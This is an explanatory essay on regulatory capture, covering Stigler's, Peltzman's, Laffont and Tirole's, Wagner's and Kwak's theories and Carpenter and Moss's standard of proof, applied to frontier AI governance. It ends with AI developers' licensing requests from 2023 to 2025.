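# Regulatory capture and the governance of frontier AI

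## What regulatory capture means and what would prove it

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence on policymakers produces policy that goes against the public interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea in the twentieth century while studying railways, airlines, broadcasters and drug companies. More recently, politicians, executives and campaigners have applied it to artificial intelligence, where a few companies build the most capable systems, know the most about them, and take a large part in the debate over how governments should control them. Some critics think these companies want strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, while others think they want rules too weak to restrain anyone. Either outcome would be capture, but either accusation could be wrong in a given case.

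### Two views of regulation

For much of the twentieth century, most economists followed the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou in treating regulation as the work of a benevolent planner who steps in where markets fail, such as when a factory pollutes a river at no cost to itself, a monopoly overcharges, or a patient cannot tell a safe medicine from a dangerous one. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, connect this view with the growth of the American regulatory state, from 10 federal agencies with 15,000 workers in the 1900s to 117 agencies with 1.4 million in 2019.

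In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued against the view that regulation serves the public. He and Claire Friedland had earlier looked for evidence that regulating electricity companies lowered prices for consumers, and had found none. *The theory of economic regulation* explains why regulation lasts even when it fails at its stated purpose: industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, and it works mainly for their benefit. The state can forbid and compel, which no company can do, and a company that gets the state to use this power on its behalf can keep competitors out more cheaply than it could by its own efforts.

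Airlines were one of Stigler's examples. In 1938, Congress gave the federal government authority over fares, routes and safety (Navasarkian, 2022, *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*). The Civil Aeronautics Board came to control fares and routes. Stigler pointed out that, by 1971, the board had not let any new trunk airline (a carrier on the main routes) start up since 1938. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that the protected airlines could charge as much as 50 to 100 per cent more than they could have without the board. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the board.

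Stigler's claim has not held up "as a rule". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing in ProMarket, calls it false as a generalisation, though he would object much less to a version about "some important cases". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point to consumer and environmental laws that passed despite industry opposition. They also point to the deregulation of airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas around 1980, which would be surprising if industries controlled their regulators. Capture is therefore a possibility that has to be checked case by case.

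### Influence, failure and capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) offers a usable definition of regulatory capture for AI policy. It counts a policy outcome as capture only if the outcome is against the public interest and resulted from industry influence on policymakers. The definition adapts earlier work by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Liam Wren-Lewis.

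Industry influence alone is therefore not enough to establish capture. Suppose a draft rule requires a safety test that nobody can run. A company's engineers explain why, and the ministry writes a better test. The industry has changed the policy, and the public has benefited. Wei and colleagues consider some participation of this kind inevitable and desirable, especially in AI, where officials lack technical expertise and cannot see much of what happens inside the companies.

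A bad rule with no industry influence behind it is not capture either. The economist Andrei Shleifer, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, gives the example of the European Union's purchase of Covid-19 vaccines. Shleifer, who says he has no inside knowledge, thinks the officials in charge saw their job as getting a low price. They got one, but the contracts required only best efforts from manufacturers, and Europe ran short when buyers elsewhere bid more. Shleifer estimates that the policy led to hundreds of billions of dollars in lost output and probably thousands of deaths. It was a terrible policy, but on his account no company had to corrupt anyone for it to happen.

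Capture also comes in degrees. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) calls capture weak when industry influence has made a regulation less useful than it could be, but the public still gains from having it. Capture is strong when the public would do better with no regulation or a complete replacement. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, expresses this as a formula, where B is the benefits of a regulation, K is its costs and C is the benefit lost to capture. Capture is weak as long as B − K − C stays above η, the smallest net benefit that would justify regulating at all. For example, suppose η is zero, the benefits are 100 and the costs are 40. Capture that destroys 30 is weak because it leaves a net benefit of 30, while capture that destroys 70 is strong because it leaves a net loss of 10. Showing that lobbying made a law worse is therefore not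 enough to show that the public would be better off without it.

### Adding rules and removing them

Stigler was thinking of capture that adds rules. The established airlines gained from a barrier to entry, which is a cost or legal requirement that new competitors must meet and that protects the firms already in the market. Carpenter and Moss also describe the opposite, which they call corrosive capture. In this form, organised firms make a regulation less strict than the legislature intended, or than would serve the public interest. They may get the text softened or the enforcement relaxed. They may also get the matter moved to a friendlier authority. Carpenter and Moss give an example of this from banking, where two federal agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal savings institutions. Lawyers call it preemption when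 a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject.

Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now probably much more common than the kind Stigler described. Part of the reason may be that firms find it easier to unite behind lower costs for all of them than behind a barrier that helps some and hurts the rest. But Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation less likely to count as capture when voters have approved it through repeated elections than when an agency starts it on its own. This distinction matters for AI because so much of the fight over regulation takes place in legislatures.

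Wei and colleagues found that most commentators on AI governance use "regulatory capture" only in its older, narrow sense, to mean established companies backing strict rules, such as licences, to block newcomers. A recent example is *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), in which the law professor Dickinson expects the big technology companies to shape any rules that bind them, and counts this among the reasons for passing very little AI-specific law. Only under the wider meaning can a weak AI law, or the absence of one, count as capture, and most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about those outcomes.

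### The standard of proof

Capture is easier to suspect than to prove. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a murder inquiry. If neighbours saw a son quarrel bitterly with his father a few days before the father was killed, the police have reason to suspect the son but nowhere near enough evidence to convict him. They complain that writers on regulation often conclude that capture has occurred on similarly weak evidence. One frequently cited example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had set up the railway regulator, because the regulator would come round to the railways' view in time. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one man with an interest in the outcome predicted it.

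Stigler's method was also loose. He proposed to identify who gains from a policy and infer from this what its makers had intended. Carpenter, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, explains why the inference fails. A drug regulator that does nothing except learn from experience will have seen more products from old companies than from new ones, so it will be less uncertain about the old companies and reasonably trust them sooner. This gives them a lasting advantage that nobody lobbied for. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, add a simpler possibility, that the industry and the public sometimes want the same thing.

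That seems to have happened in American radio. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep rivals off the air. Moss and Carpenter report that when David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the historical record, they found no evidence that broadcasters had applied improper pressure. They found instead that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and reception good.

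Carpenter and Moss set a high standard of proof for claims of capture. The claimant should present a model of the public interest that an opponent could challenge and refute, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The claimant should also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss concede that this standard will miss some real capture, but they think mistaken claims of capture are more common than missed cases.

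For particular AI rules it helps to separate the industry's effort from its success, because the two leave different traces. Lobbying registers and published letters often document effort. Success tends to happen in private. The standard then becomes a three-part test:

1. Did the outcome depart from a stated public interest?
2. Did the industry seek that departure?
3. Did the industry's influence cause it, at least in appreciable part?

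A case counts as capture only if the answer to every question is yes. A company that lobbied and lost tried to exert influence, and one that won a change that served the public did exert it, but neither case is capture.

Very few cases meet the standard for proving capture. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest of any American example. Critics widely held that it failed the public, and in 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. Even so, Carpenter and Moss conclude that proof that the airlines helped cause the policy "remains elusive". If the evidence is incomplete even in the best American case, it will also be incomplete in AI cases that are only a few years old.

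### Some terms from AI governance

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that makes one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Few companies are frontier developers because training such a model is extremely expensive. These developers see a new model before any government official does.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, used to judge the model's risk. Testers might check whether the model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, or whether it breaks into a computer system after being told to stay out. The results depend on how hard the testers push the model and how much access they have, so who they are matters a good deal.

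A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model passes a threshold, such as delaying release or tightening security. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Companies began writing these documents before laws required them, so legislators looking for something to copy may start from the industry's own text.

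A safety institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests frontier models, usually without the power to compel a developer to cooperate or to block a release. An institute without these powers depends on developers' goodwill for access, even when everyone behaves well.

### One invented rule, several verdicts

Suppose a bill would require an independent body to evaluate every frontier model before release. The frontier developers object. The law that passes lets each developer run its own evaluations under its own safety framework and publish a summary. It also exempts small companies. Is this regulatory capture?

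If the public interest is preventing harm, the answer to the first question is yes, because the law lost its independent check. If innovation comes first, the final text is an improvement and there was no departure, because compulsory outside testing would have slowed releases and burdened new firms most. If the goal is transparency, the answer depends on what the law is compared with, since the public learns less than it would have under the bill but more than it would have with no law. People who work on AI policy do hold these different goals, and the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 of them, including competitiveness, privacy and legal certainty.

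Coglianese's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* traces disagreements about capture to people's definitions, their assumptions about what would otherwise have happened, and their values. These disagreements do not make every claim about capture equally sound, and Coglianese does not conclude that they do. An analyst can choose the benchmark before looking at who gained, and can take it from the goals that lawmakers announced. This is probably the best available procedure, but developers who lobbied early enough may have shaped those goals, in which case the law can fully meet its stated purpose and still be a product of capture. Reading the first drafts and early speeches as well as the finished statute partly addresses this problem.

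A developer's letter asking for self-evaluation would show that the industry sought the change, but not that its lobbying caused it. Stronger evidence would be the letter's wording appearing in the statute, or a neighbouring state passing the same bill with the independent check intact after developers stayed out of the debate there.

### Other reasons for a weak rule

If the bill's sponsor dropped the independent check after meeting the developers, lobbying may explain it, but the sponsor may also have come to believe, or always have believed, that governments should leave new technology alone. Shleifer thinks the trading of favours that Stigler described is probably the most important single cause of bad regulation, but he also lists ideology, ignorance and the narrow missions of agencies as separate causes. Dates can help distinguish these explanations, because a politician who held the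 view before the AI companies began lobbying did not get it from them.

Concern about rivalry with China is harder to separate from industry influence. A legislator who has never met a lobbyist may sincerely fear that strict rules would give China the lead. But interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies make the same argument to officials. Carpenter and Moss would count a shift in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and firms had deliberately promoted it for their own benefit.

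Agencies are also under political control, and may go easy on an industry because the presidents, ministers or legislatures they answer to want them to. Moss and Carpenter cite a study of American mine-safety enforcement in which Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees had a measurable effect beyond the industry's influence. They also cite Christopher Carrigan's work on the agency that oversaw offshore oil drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. The agency had a reputation as a textbook case of capture, but Carrigan found that some of the pressure in the industry's favour came from voters, and from elected legislators who had given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile.

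Lack of expertise can produce the same pattern. Nolan McCarty argues in the same volume that when a subject is very complex, even regulators who sincerely pursue the public interest need specialised information from business, and their decisions may therefore favour business. He adds that this can be the best available outcome if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated. Frontier AI is also a very complex subject on which regulators need specialised information from business.

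The sponsor may also have dropped independent testing to win the votes needed to pass the rest of the bill. Most laws pass through such compromises, which disappoint those who wanted the strictest rules. They start to look like capture only if the industry was the reason the bill lacked those votes.

A single policy can have several of these causes. Shleifer's example is American fire departments. Between 1987 and 2017 the number of fires fell by 43 per cent while the number of firefighters rose by 54 per cent, and crews now race ambulances to medical emergencies, where Shleifer thinks they save few lives if any. In Shleifer's account, ignorance created the practice, and the firefighters' unions have since made it impossible to end. A weak AI rule could likewise begin as an honest mistake and last because developers defend it. The three-part test would then give one answer about why the rule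 passed and another about why nobody has repaired it.

### Capture as an accusation

Calling a regulator captured condemns it, which makes the label useful to people who have lost an argument. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, argues that losers in regulatory policy apply the label differently from winners. The paper uses 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to test whether organisations that fail to get their way are more likely to call the process captured. Carpenter now doubts that the term is worth keeping, because people apply it so lazily.

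In AI policy, the accusation of capture is also a lobbying tool. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors who allege capture when it suits them, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A company that opposes a licensing rule will win little sympathy by saying that the rule would cost it money. It will do better by saying that its larger competitors want the rule in order to crush start-ups. If it defeats a rule the public needed this way, it has used a complaint about barriers to entry to bring about corrosive capture. Whatever the accuser's motive, the larger competitors may want the rule for the reason alleged, and the evidence for that has to come from what they asked for and what they got.

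## How an industry captures its regulator: votes and money, information, shared outlook

A company may ask for a rule and get it without having influenced the decision. To show influence, an investigator needs an account of how the company could have swayed the people who made the decision. In Stigler's account, the influence comes through votes and money. Later writers looked at what regulators know and who tells them, and at whom regulators admire and spend time with. Each account predicts different evidence, so it matters which one a claim of capture relies on.

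### What industries want from the state

Stigler saw regulation as something industries buy and politicians sell. An industry may want a subsidy, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), or official prices that stop its members from undercutting one another. Industries with the power to get a subsidy often ask for something else, even though a subsidy is simply money and so looks like the best of these.

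Stigler's example is American oil. The government limited imports, which by his figures cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices for petroleum products. It could have given the refiners cash instead, but then every new refiner would have claimed a share. From this Stigler hypothesized that any industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. In trucking, firms were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new federal certificates, but the number of licensed carriers had fallen steadily while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

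Even an industry that wins favourable regulation does not get the rules a cartel would write for itself. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so regulation benefits them out of proportion to their size. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily consumption, and the percentage was lower for larger refiners. An exemption for small companies in an AI law therefore does not rule out capture by large ones.

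### What politicians want in return

An industry that wants regulation has to supply the votes and resources a political party needs. The resources may be campaign contributions, a businessman's time as head of a fund-raising committee, or jobs for party workers. In Stigler's example, if a representative refuses ten large industries the favours they want, those industries will fund a more obliging successor. The people whom the favours would have harmed will not rally to support the representative, because each favour costs each of them too little to notice.

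Stigler built here on the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which explains why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a rule is worth $200 million to each of five firms and costs each of 130 million households $10. The firms gain $1 billion and the households lose $1.3 billion, so the country is $300 million worse off. If lobbying for the rule costs $50 million, any one of the firms would make money by paying for all of it.

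The households could match that campaign with 39 cents each, but they probably won't. Reading the bill and writing to a representative takes an afternoon, which is worth more than the $10 at stake, and one letter will almost certainly not change the vote. If other people defeat the rule, the household saves its $10 anyway. Every household has the same reason to wait for the others, so a rule that loses the country money can pass with hardly any organised opposition.

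Dickinson uses this reasoning to predict that the big technology companies will shape their own rules. The prediction is less clear when companies want different things. Olson's argument explains why households lose to firms, but it doesn't predict which firm will win if a frontier developer wants a licensing rule and a venture capital investor wants no rule, since both have large stakes and few members to organise.

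### Trucks, barbers and vets

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Their influence was obvious in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck serving two or more railway stations, and so competing with the railway, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while one serving a single station could carry 14,000.

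Stigler compared truck weight limits across states. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, because farmers were politically powerful. He also expected higher limits where the roads could bear the weight and where the average railway haul was long, because trucks competed poorly over long distances and railways would object to them less. All three factors were statistically significant and worked in the expected direction.

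This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a benevolent planner would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, and perhaps in places where farmers had more use for them. Only the length of the railway haul points clearly to the railways' interests.

The other test used the year in which each state first licensed an occupation, such as barbering. Stigler expected large occupations, and those concentrated in cities, to get licensing laws sooner because they had more votes or were easier to organise. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. When he pooled the occupations, concentration in cities had a clear effect (t = 4.00, where anything above about 2 usually counts as significant), but size did not (t = 0.59). Vets' customers, livestock farmers, were a distinct group who could organise against higher fees. States with a lot of livestock relative to their rural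 population licensed vets later, as the theory predicts.

Stigler admitted that his data were crude and that his comparison of occupations added only a "modicum" of support. A critique in ProMarket says he used the most basic kind of regression, without checking whether the results held up under other methods, and that two brief case studies are hardly a survey of regulation in general. Within three years of Stigler's article, Posner (1974) argued in *Theories of Economic Regulation* that the economists' version of capture theory was the most promising one available, but that both the theory and the research supposedly supporting it had significant weaknesses.

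### Why capture is normally partial

Events were a bigger problem for Stigler's theory than his statistics were. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes the economist Sam Peltzman, who thinks the theory fits trucking and occupational licensing but has trouble explaining the environmental and other "social regulation" that was spreading as Stigler wrote. The deregulation around 1980 was also hard to explain, since most of the big airlines and the trucking industry had opposed it at first.

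Peltzman had by then proposed a more flexible version, in a 1976 article called *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*. In his model a politician sets a price so as to get as much political support as possible. Support is M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. It falls as the price rises, because customers vote, and it rises with profit, because a richer industry has more to give. Write M_p for the effect on support of a slightly higher price, which is negative, and M_π for the effect of slightly more profit, which is positive. Profit itself depends on the price, and π'(p) is the amount by which it grows when the price goes up a little. The politician stops raising the price when the support gained from the industry equals the support lost among customers:

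M_π·π'(p) = −M_p

The right-hand side is positive, so π'(p) must be positive too, which means the industry would earn more at a higher price. A monopolist would raise the price until profit stopped growing, at π'(p) = 0, so the politician's price is lower than the monopoly price. It is normally higher than the competitive price, as long as the first small increase above that price gains more support by raising profits than it loses by raising consumers' costs.

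A hypothetical industry has costs of $20 a unit and sells 120 − p units at a price of p dollars. Competition would bring the price down to $20, and a monopolist would charge $70. If a politician sets the price, and loses as much support from each $1 increase as he gains from $40 of extra industry profit, he will set it at $50. The industry then earns $2,100, compared with $2,500 at the monopoly price.

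Peltzman's version can explain why consumers and environmentalists sometimes win. When they organise, a high price or a dirty factory loses the politician more support, and policy shifts in their favour. It may also explain some deregulation, because an industry whose protected profits have shrunk has less to offer for keeping them. Trucking fits less well, since the truckers evidently still thought their protection worth fighting for. The theory's flexibility also makes it hard to test, because nobody can observe M directly and some version of it will fit almost any price between the competitive and monopoly levels.

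Most AI laws are compromises. Peltzman's self-interested politician would produce a compromise, but so would a conscientious one weighing safety against innovation. The fact that developers got part of what they wanted is therefore not evidence for either account.

The evidence for capture through votes and money would be much stronger if a legislator rewrote a provision soon after companies offered money or threatened to fund an opponent, especially if no new argument had come up in between. Because American states write their own AI laws, a researcher could also use Stigler's method of comparing states to check whether similar bills come out weaker where AI companies employ more people or spend more on campaigns. It would count against this kind of capture if the companies spent heavily and lost, if the biggest spenders ended up with the heaviest obligations, or if voting records showed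 that the legislators who took the money had already held the same position. Donors like to back politicians who already agree with them, so total spending on lobbying or campaigns is weak evidence by itself.

Stigler's point about controlling entry may also apply less strongly to frontier AI than to airlines. The cost of training already keeps most rivals out, so established developers gain less from a licensing rule than the airlines did. They might still want one to protect themselves from cheaper imitators.

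### An agency that hides what it knows

Stigler said little about what regulators know. A legislature often cannot tell whether a company's claims about its costs or risks are true, so it relies on an agency to find out. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal publication 1991), Laffont and Tirole showed how a company could exploit this arrangement even if the legislature were perfectly honest.

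Their model has a company, an agency and Congress. The company knows how efficient its technology is. The agency sometimes finds out, and Congress learns of it only if the agency reports it. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it has found and claim it found nothing. An efficient company wants the agency to hide the evidence, because Congress lets the company keep more profit when it cannot tell that the company is efficient.

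In a simplified example, the public needs a service that only one company can supply, and the company's cost is either 10 or 60. The legislature pays 60 unless the agency proves that the cost is 10. A low-cost company makes a profit of 50 if the agency withholds its proof and nothing if the agency presents it. Economists call this 50 a rent, meaning profit beyond what competition would allow that a firm earns from private knowledge or a favourable rule.

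The company would spend up to 50 to keep the official quiet. Laffont and Tirole note that cash bribes are possible but uncommon. More often a company can offer the hope of a later job, friendship, freedom from public criticism, or help through elected politicians with influence over the agency. These favours cost the company more than they are worth to the official. If each unit the company spends is worth only 0.2 to the official, the most it can offer is worth 50 × 0.2 = 10, and the legislature can keep the official honest by paying a reward of at least 10 for proof. A reward of 10 is worthwhile for the legislature because the proof saves it 50.

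In Laffont and Tirole's notation, a favour worth 1 to the official costs the company 1 + λ, so the reward must be at least the company's stake divided by 1 + λ. In the example, λ is 4. A ban on gifts, or a waiting period before officials can join the company, makes favours harder to deliver and raises λ, which lowers the reward needed. If each unit the company spent on favours were worth only 0.1 to the official, a reward of 5 would be enough. If favours were as good as cash, the reward would have to be the full 50, and the legislature would save nothing by getting the proof.

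The legislature's other option is to reduce what a low-cost company gains from the regulator's silence. If it pays only 40 when it has no proof that the cost is low, that gain falls to 30 and the necessary reward falls to 6. But a company whose cost really is 60 will then refuse to supply the service. In the full model, the legislature can see what the company spent but not how hard its managers tried to save money. It can instead tie the company's payment more closely to its spending, so that an efficient company gains little by passing for an inefficient one. An inefficient company then has less reason to economise, and the public pays for the waste.

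The threat of capture can make policy worse even if no official ever accepts a favour. In Laffont and Tirole's comparison, actual collusion is the tip of an iceberg, and the rules organisations adopt to prevent it are the larger part underwater. Those rules may look clumsy to someone who has never seen the collusion they are meant to prevent.

They also found that pressure from opposing groups does not always cancel out. In one version of the model, local residents dislike the company's pollution. The company wants Congress to stay ignorant so that it can keep its profit. The residents want the same, because an ignorant Congress settles for lower output and therefore less pollution. As long as Congress cannot shut the company down, better-organised residents increase the company's profit. Consumers who want high output and low prices have no influence of this kind, since they gain nothing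 by paying the agency to hide the truth.

An AI developer that kept quiet about a dangerous ability found in its tests would be like the low-cost company that keeps quiet. If a regulator found out and said nothing, the developer might avoid months of delay. It would be evidence of this kind of capture if an official knew of the unfavourable result, left it out of a report, and later received something of value from the company. For a safety institute that depends on developers' goodwill, that could be continued access to their models. If a body regularly published unfavourable results and lost nothing by it, that would be evidence against this kind of capture.

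The comparison has limits. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants only the public good, an assumption they call an oversimplification. They also assume that the company knows the truth about itself. A developer may not know what its model can do, in which case no one is deliberately keeping the regulator ignorant.

### An agency with too much to read

Regulators can also lose control because they receive too much information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens in the United States, where an agency that proposes a rule must consider all the comments people send in. Agencies lack the limits that courts use to protect themselves from excessive information. An appeals court limits the number of pages in a brief, and sometimes even the margins and font size, and a trial judge can exclude repetitive evidence.

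A well-funded company can therefore send letters, technical studies, follow-up memoranda and petitions for reconsideration, and back them with a credible threat to sue. The agency's staff have to work through all of it, and so do the environmental or consumer groups on the other side if they want to stay in the argument. As the debate gets more technical, these groups' costs rise and it becomes harder to explain to donors why it matters. Some of them give up, occasionally halfway through. The agency is then left with only the industry's evidence and lawyers, and Wagner thinks this probably affects at least some of the choices in the final rule. Staff who are short of time may even be relieved to let the industry write the text.

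In Wagner's account, information capture can happen even to an agency that is determined to resist it, and even when companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. This makes it hard to apply Carpenter and Moss's three-part test, which requires that the industry sought the outcome. A company that sent 2,000 pages because its engineers were thorough has helped produce a lopsided rule, but it hasn't captured the agency under that test. Internal plans to exhaust the opposition would show that intent, but outsiders rarely see them.

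Wagner's main example is the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic chemicals. She also cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who thought an agency was most at risk when a policy benefited the whole population but its costs fell on a small group, unless an energetic campaigner acted for the public. A law to prevent AI disasters fits this description, since a few developers bear the cost and everyone shares the benefit. But the duty to consider every comment applies to agencies making rules, not to the legislatures and presidents that have made much of American AI policy. The overload would have to affect them in some other way.

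### The expertise gap in AI

Too little information and too much are both problems for a regulator because it cannot check what a company tells it. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel attributes this weakness in AI regulation to the concentration of expertise inside the companies. Governments have small budgets compared with developers' research spending, and they lose specialists to higher salaries. Intellectual property rights keep much of the relevant information private, and the technology may have changed by the time an official understands it. A developer can send a regulator more information than it can process, or only the findings that suit the developer, and a regulator without its own experts may not notice.

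Regulators can learn from the companies in several ways that Von Knebel reviews, such as borrowing staff from industry, appointing advisory panels and running joint research projects. All of them bring officials closer to the people they oversee, and an agency that uses them instead of building its own expertise can end up more dependent than before. As one warning, Von Knebel cites Boeing, which lobbied to certify its own aircraft, and critical faults in the 737 MAX went undetected.

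One of the brief's examples is the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had 52 members, only four of them ethicists. One participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight". The group removed proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens from its ethics guidelines, and the industry representatives were pleased with the "positive vision" that remained. This suggests capture, but the number of ethicists doesn't show how many of the other 48 members spoke for companies, or whether the companies' votes or arguments decided the matter. Some members may have thought that red lines belonged in law rather than in guidelines.

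The information gap also varies. Outside researchers can test a model once it is released, and rival developers understand one another's claims well enough to challenge them. Regulators depend on a developer most heavily for what it has not released, including new models and its internal records of how people misuse existing ones. An argument from expertise is strongest on those matters and much weaker for a rule about, say, chatbots that anyone can try.

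In AI policy, information capture should leave evidence in the documents. A regulator might repeat a developer's estimate or definition without checking it, or accept a summary when it could have asked for the test results. Consultation records might show public-interest groups taking part early and dropping out as the drafts became more technical. But a regulator that ran its own tests and rejected a company's figures evidently did not depend on the company for its information. If independent researchers later confirm that what the company said was true and complete, relying on it did the public no harm.

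### Regulators who think like the industry

An official can have good information and no interest in a better-paid job, and still favour the industry. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the older theory of capture, in which some groups win because they have more at stake and organise more easily, with a newer one, in which an industry's ideas gradually take over the regulator's thinking. Writers call this second kind cognitive or cultural capture. The law professor James Kwak gives the fullest account of how it works, which he developed to explain why American bank regulators were so accommodating before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

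*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins with a 1992 lawsuit in which a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the litigation, Citibank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant the fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its credit card business. Twenty-five states took Smiley's side in the Supreme Court, but the court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

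Kwak does not claim that this was obviously against the public interest. Freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee rules arguably makes credit cheaper for everyone, and the officials may well have believed that, along with similar things about financial deregulation in general. Kwak suggests three reasons why, on questions that experts disputed, they so often came to believe what suited the banks.

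**Identity.** People trust members of their own group more, even when the group is arbitrary. In one study, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. Bank regulators often thought of themselves as stewards of an efficient financial system, and before 2010 no federal agency had protecting consumers of financial products as its main job. That year, a team setting up the new consumer agency visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. The person, who worked for the bank's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

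**Status.** People defer to those they admire, even on subjects outside the admired person's expertise. Kwak cites a society in which great turtle hunters get more of a hearing on public affairs. In one experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, and those players received better offers in a bargaining game. The banks had wealth and glamour, and Nobel prize-winners supported some of their favourite theories. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between that model and an old rule that everyone knew was crude.

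**Relationships.** People find it harder to disappoint someone they will meet again. One study found that a supermarket cashier's productivity depended on that of the colleagues who sat behind and could watch, but only if they often worked the same shifts. Companies can afford to keep sending people to an agency after campaigners have moved on. Early in 2011, the head of the American derivatives regulator said that its staff had held 475 meetings in five months, probably more than 90 per cent of them with large institutions or corporations.

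All of this differs from persuading someone with a good argument. Suppose a developer's chief scientist tells an official that a proposed safety test will give too many false alarms, and shows the data. If the official would have changed the test after seeing the same data from an unknown student, the argument persuaded the official. If the official would have ignored the student but believed the scientist because the scientist is famous or they were at university together, the influence was cultural in Kwak's sense.

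In practice, capture is hard to distinguish from sensible trust in experts. A scientist who builds AI models probably knows more than a student about how they behave, but has no special authority on how much risk the public should accept. An official who defers to the scientist on that question too is giving the scientist's opinion too much weight.

The evidence for cultural capture of regulators is indirect. Most of the experiments used games with small stakes, and nobody has randomly assigned regulators to have friends in industry. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that cultural capture is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions always have several sufficient explanations and data on regulators' social lives are hard to find. Kwak nevertheless thinks that ignoring the possibility would leave a system that guards only against bribery. That seems a good reason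 to take precautions, but it isn't sufficient evidence that any particular agency has been captured.

The influence can also favour groups other than industry. People who join the Environmental Protection Agency probably have strong views about protecting the environment, and some critics say environmental groups have captured the agency. An AI regulator that recruited mainly from groups worried about catastrophic risk might lean towards strict rules for the same psychological reasons that bank regulators leaned towards the banks.

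Kwak expects these pressures to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it, which describes frontier AI well. The best evidence would come from comparing officials who had the same files but different amounts of contact with developers. If those with more contact moved towards the developers' position without new evidence to explain the shift, it would be reasonable to suspect cultural capture. Another sign would be an agency accepting a claim from a famous laboratory after rejecting the same claim from a little-known critic. Meeting diaries show only who had access. The case for cultural capture would be weak if the officials had held their views before they met the companies, if outsiders checked their published reasons and found them sound, or if they regularly ruled against the developers they knew best.

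## Leading developers' requests for licences and a coordinated slowdown, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities, and to take the licence away from any company that broke its safety standards. He also asked for independent audits. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and was ahead of its competitors, and the licensing he proposed looked very like the control over entry that Stigler expected industries to seek.

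Altman anticipated the obvious objection, telling the senators that he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects and that one danger of regulation was a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Gary Marcus, a retired professor and frequent critic of OpenAI who testified beside him, also wanted a new agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred that existing agencies regulate particular uses of AI. IBM's position fits Stigler's theory reasonably well, because a licence for the most capable models would have protected OpenAI and not IBM, but Marcus's position is harder to explain that way.

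Developers of open models were not reassured. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run or modify it. Meta published its models this way, and in October 2023 its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

By May 2025 Altman had changed his position. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him at a Commerce Committee hearing how a European-style system of prior government approval would affect America's chances in the AI race, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He still accepted a light federal framework.

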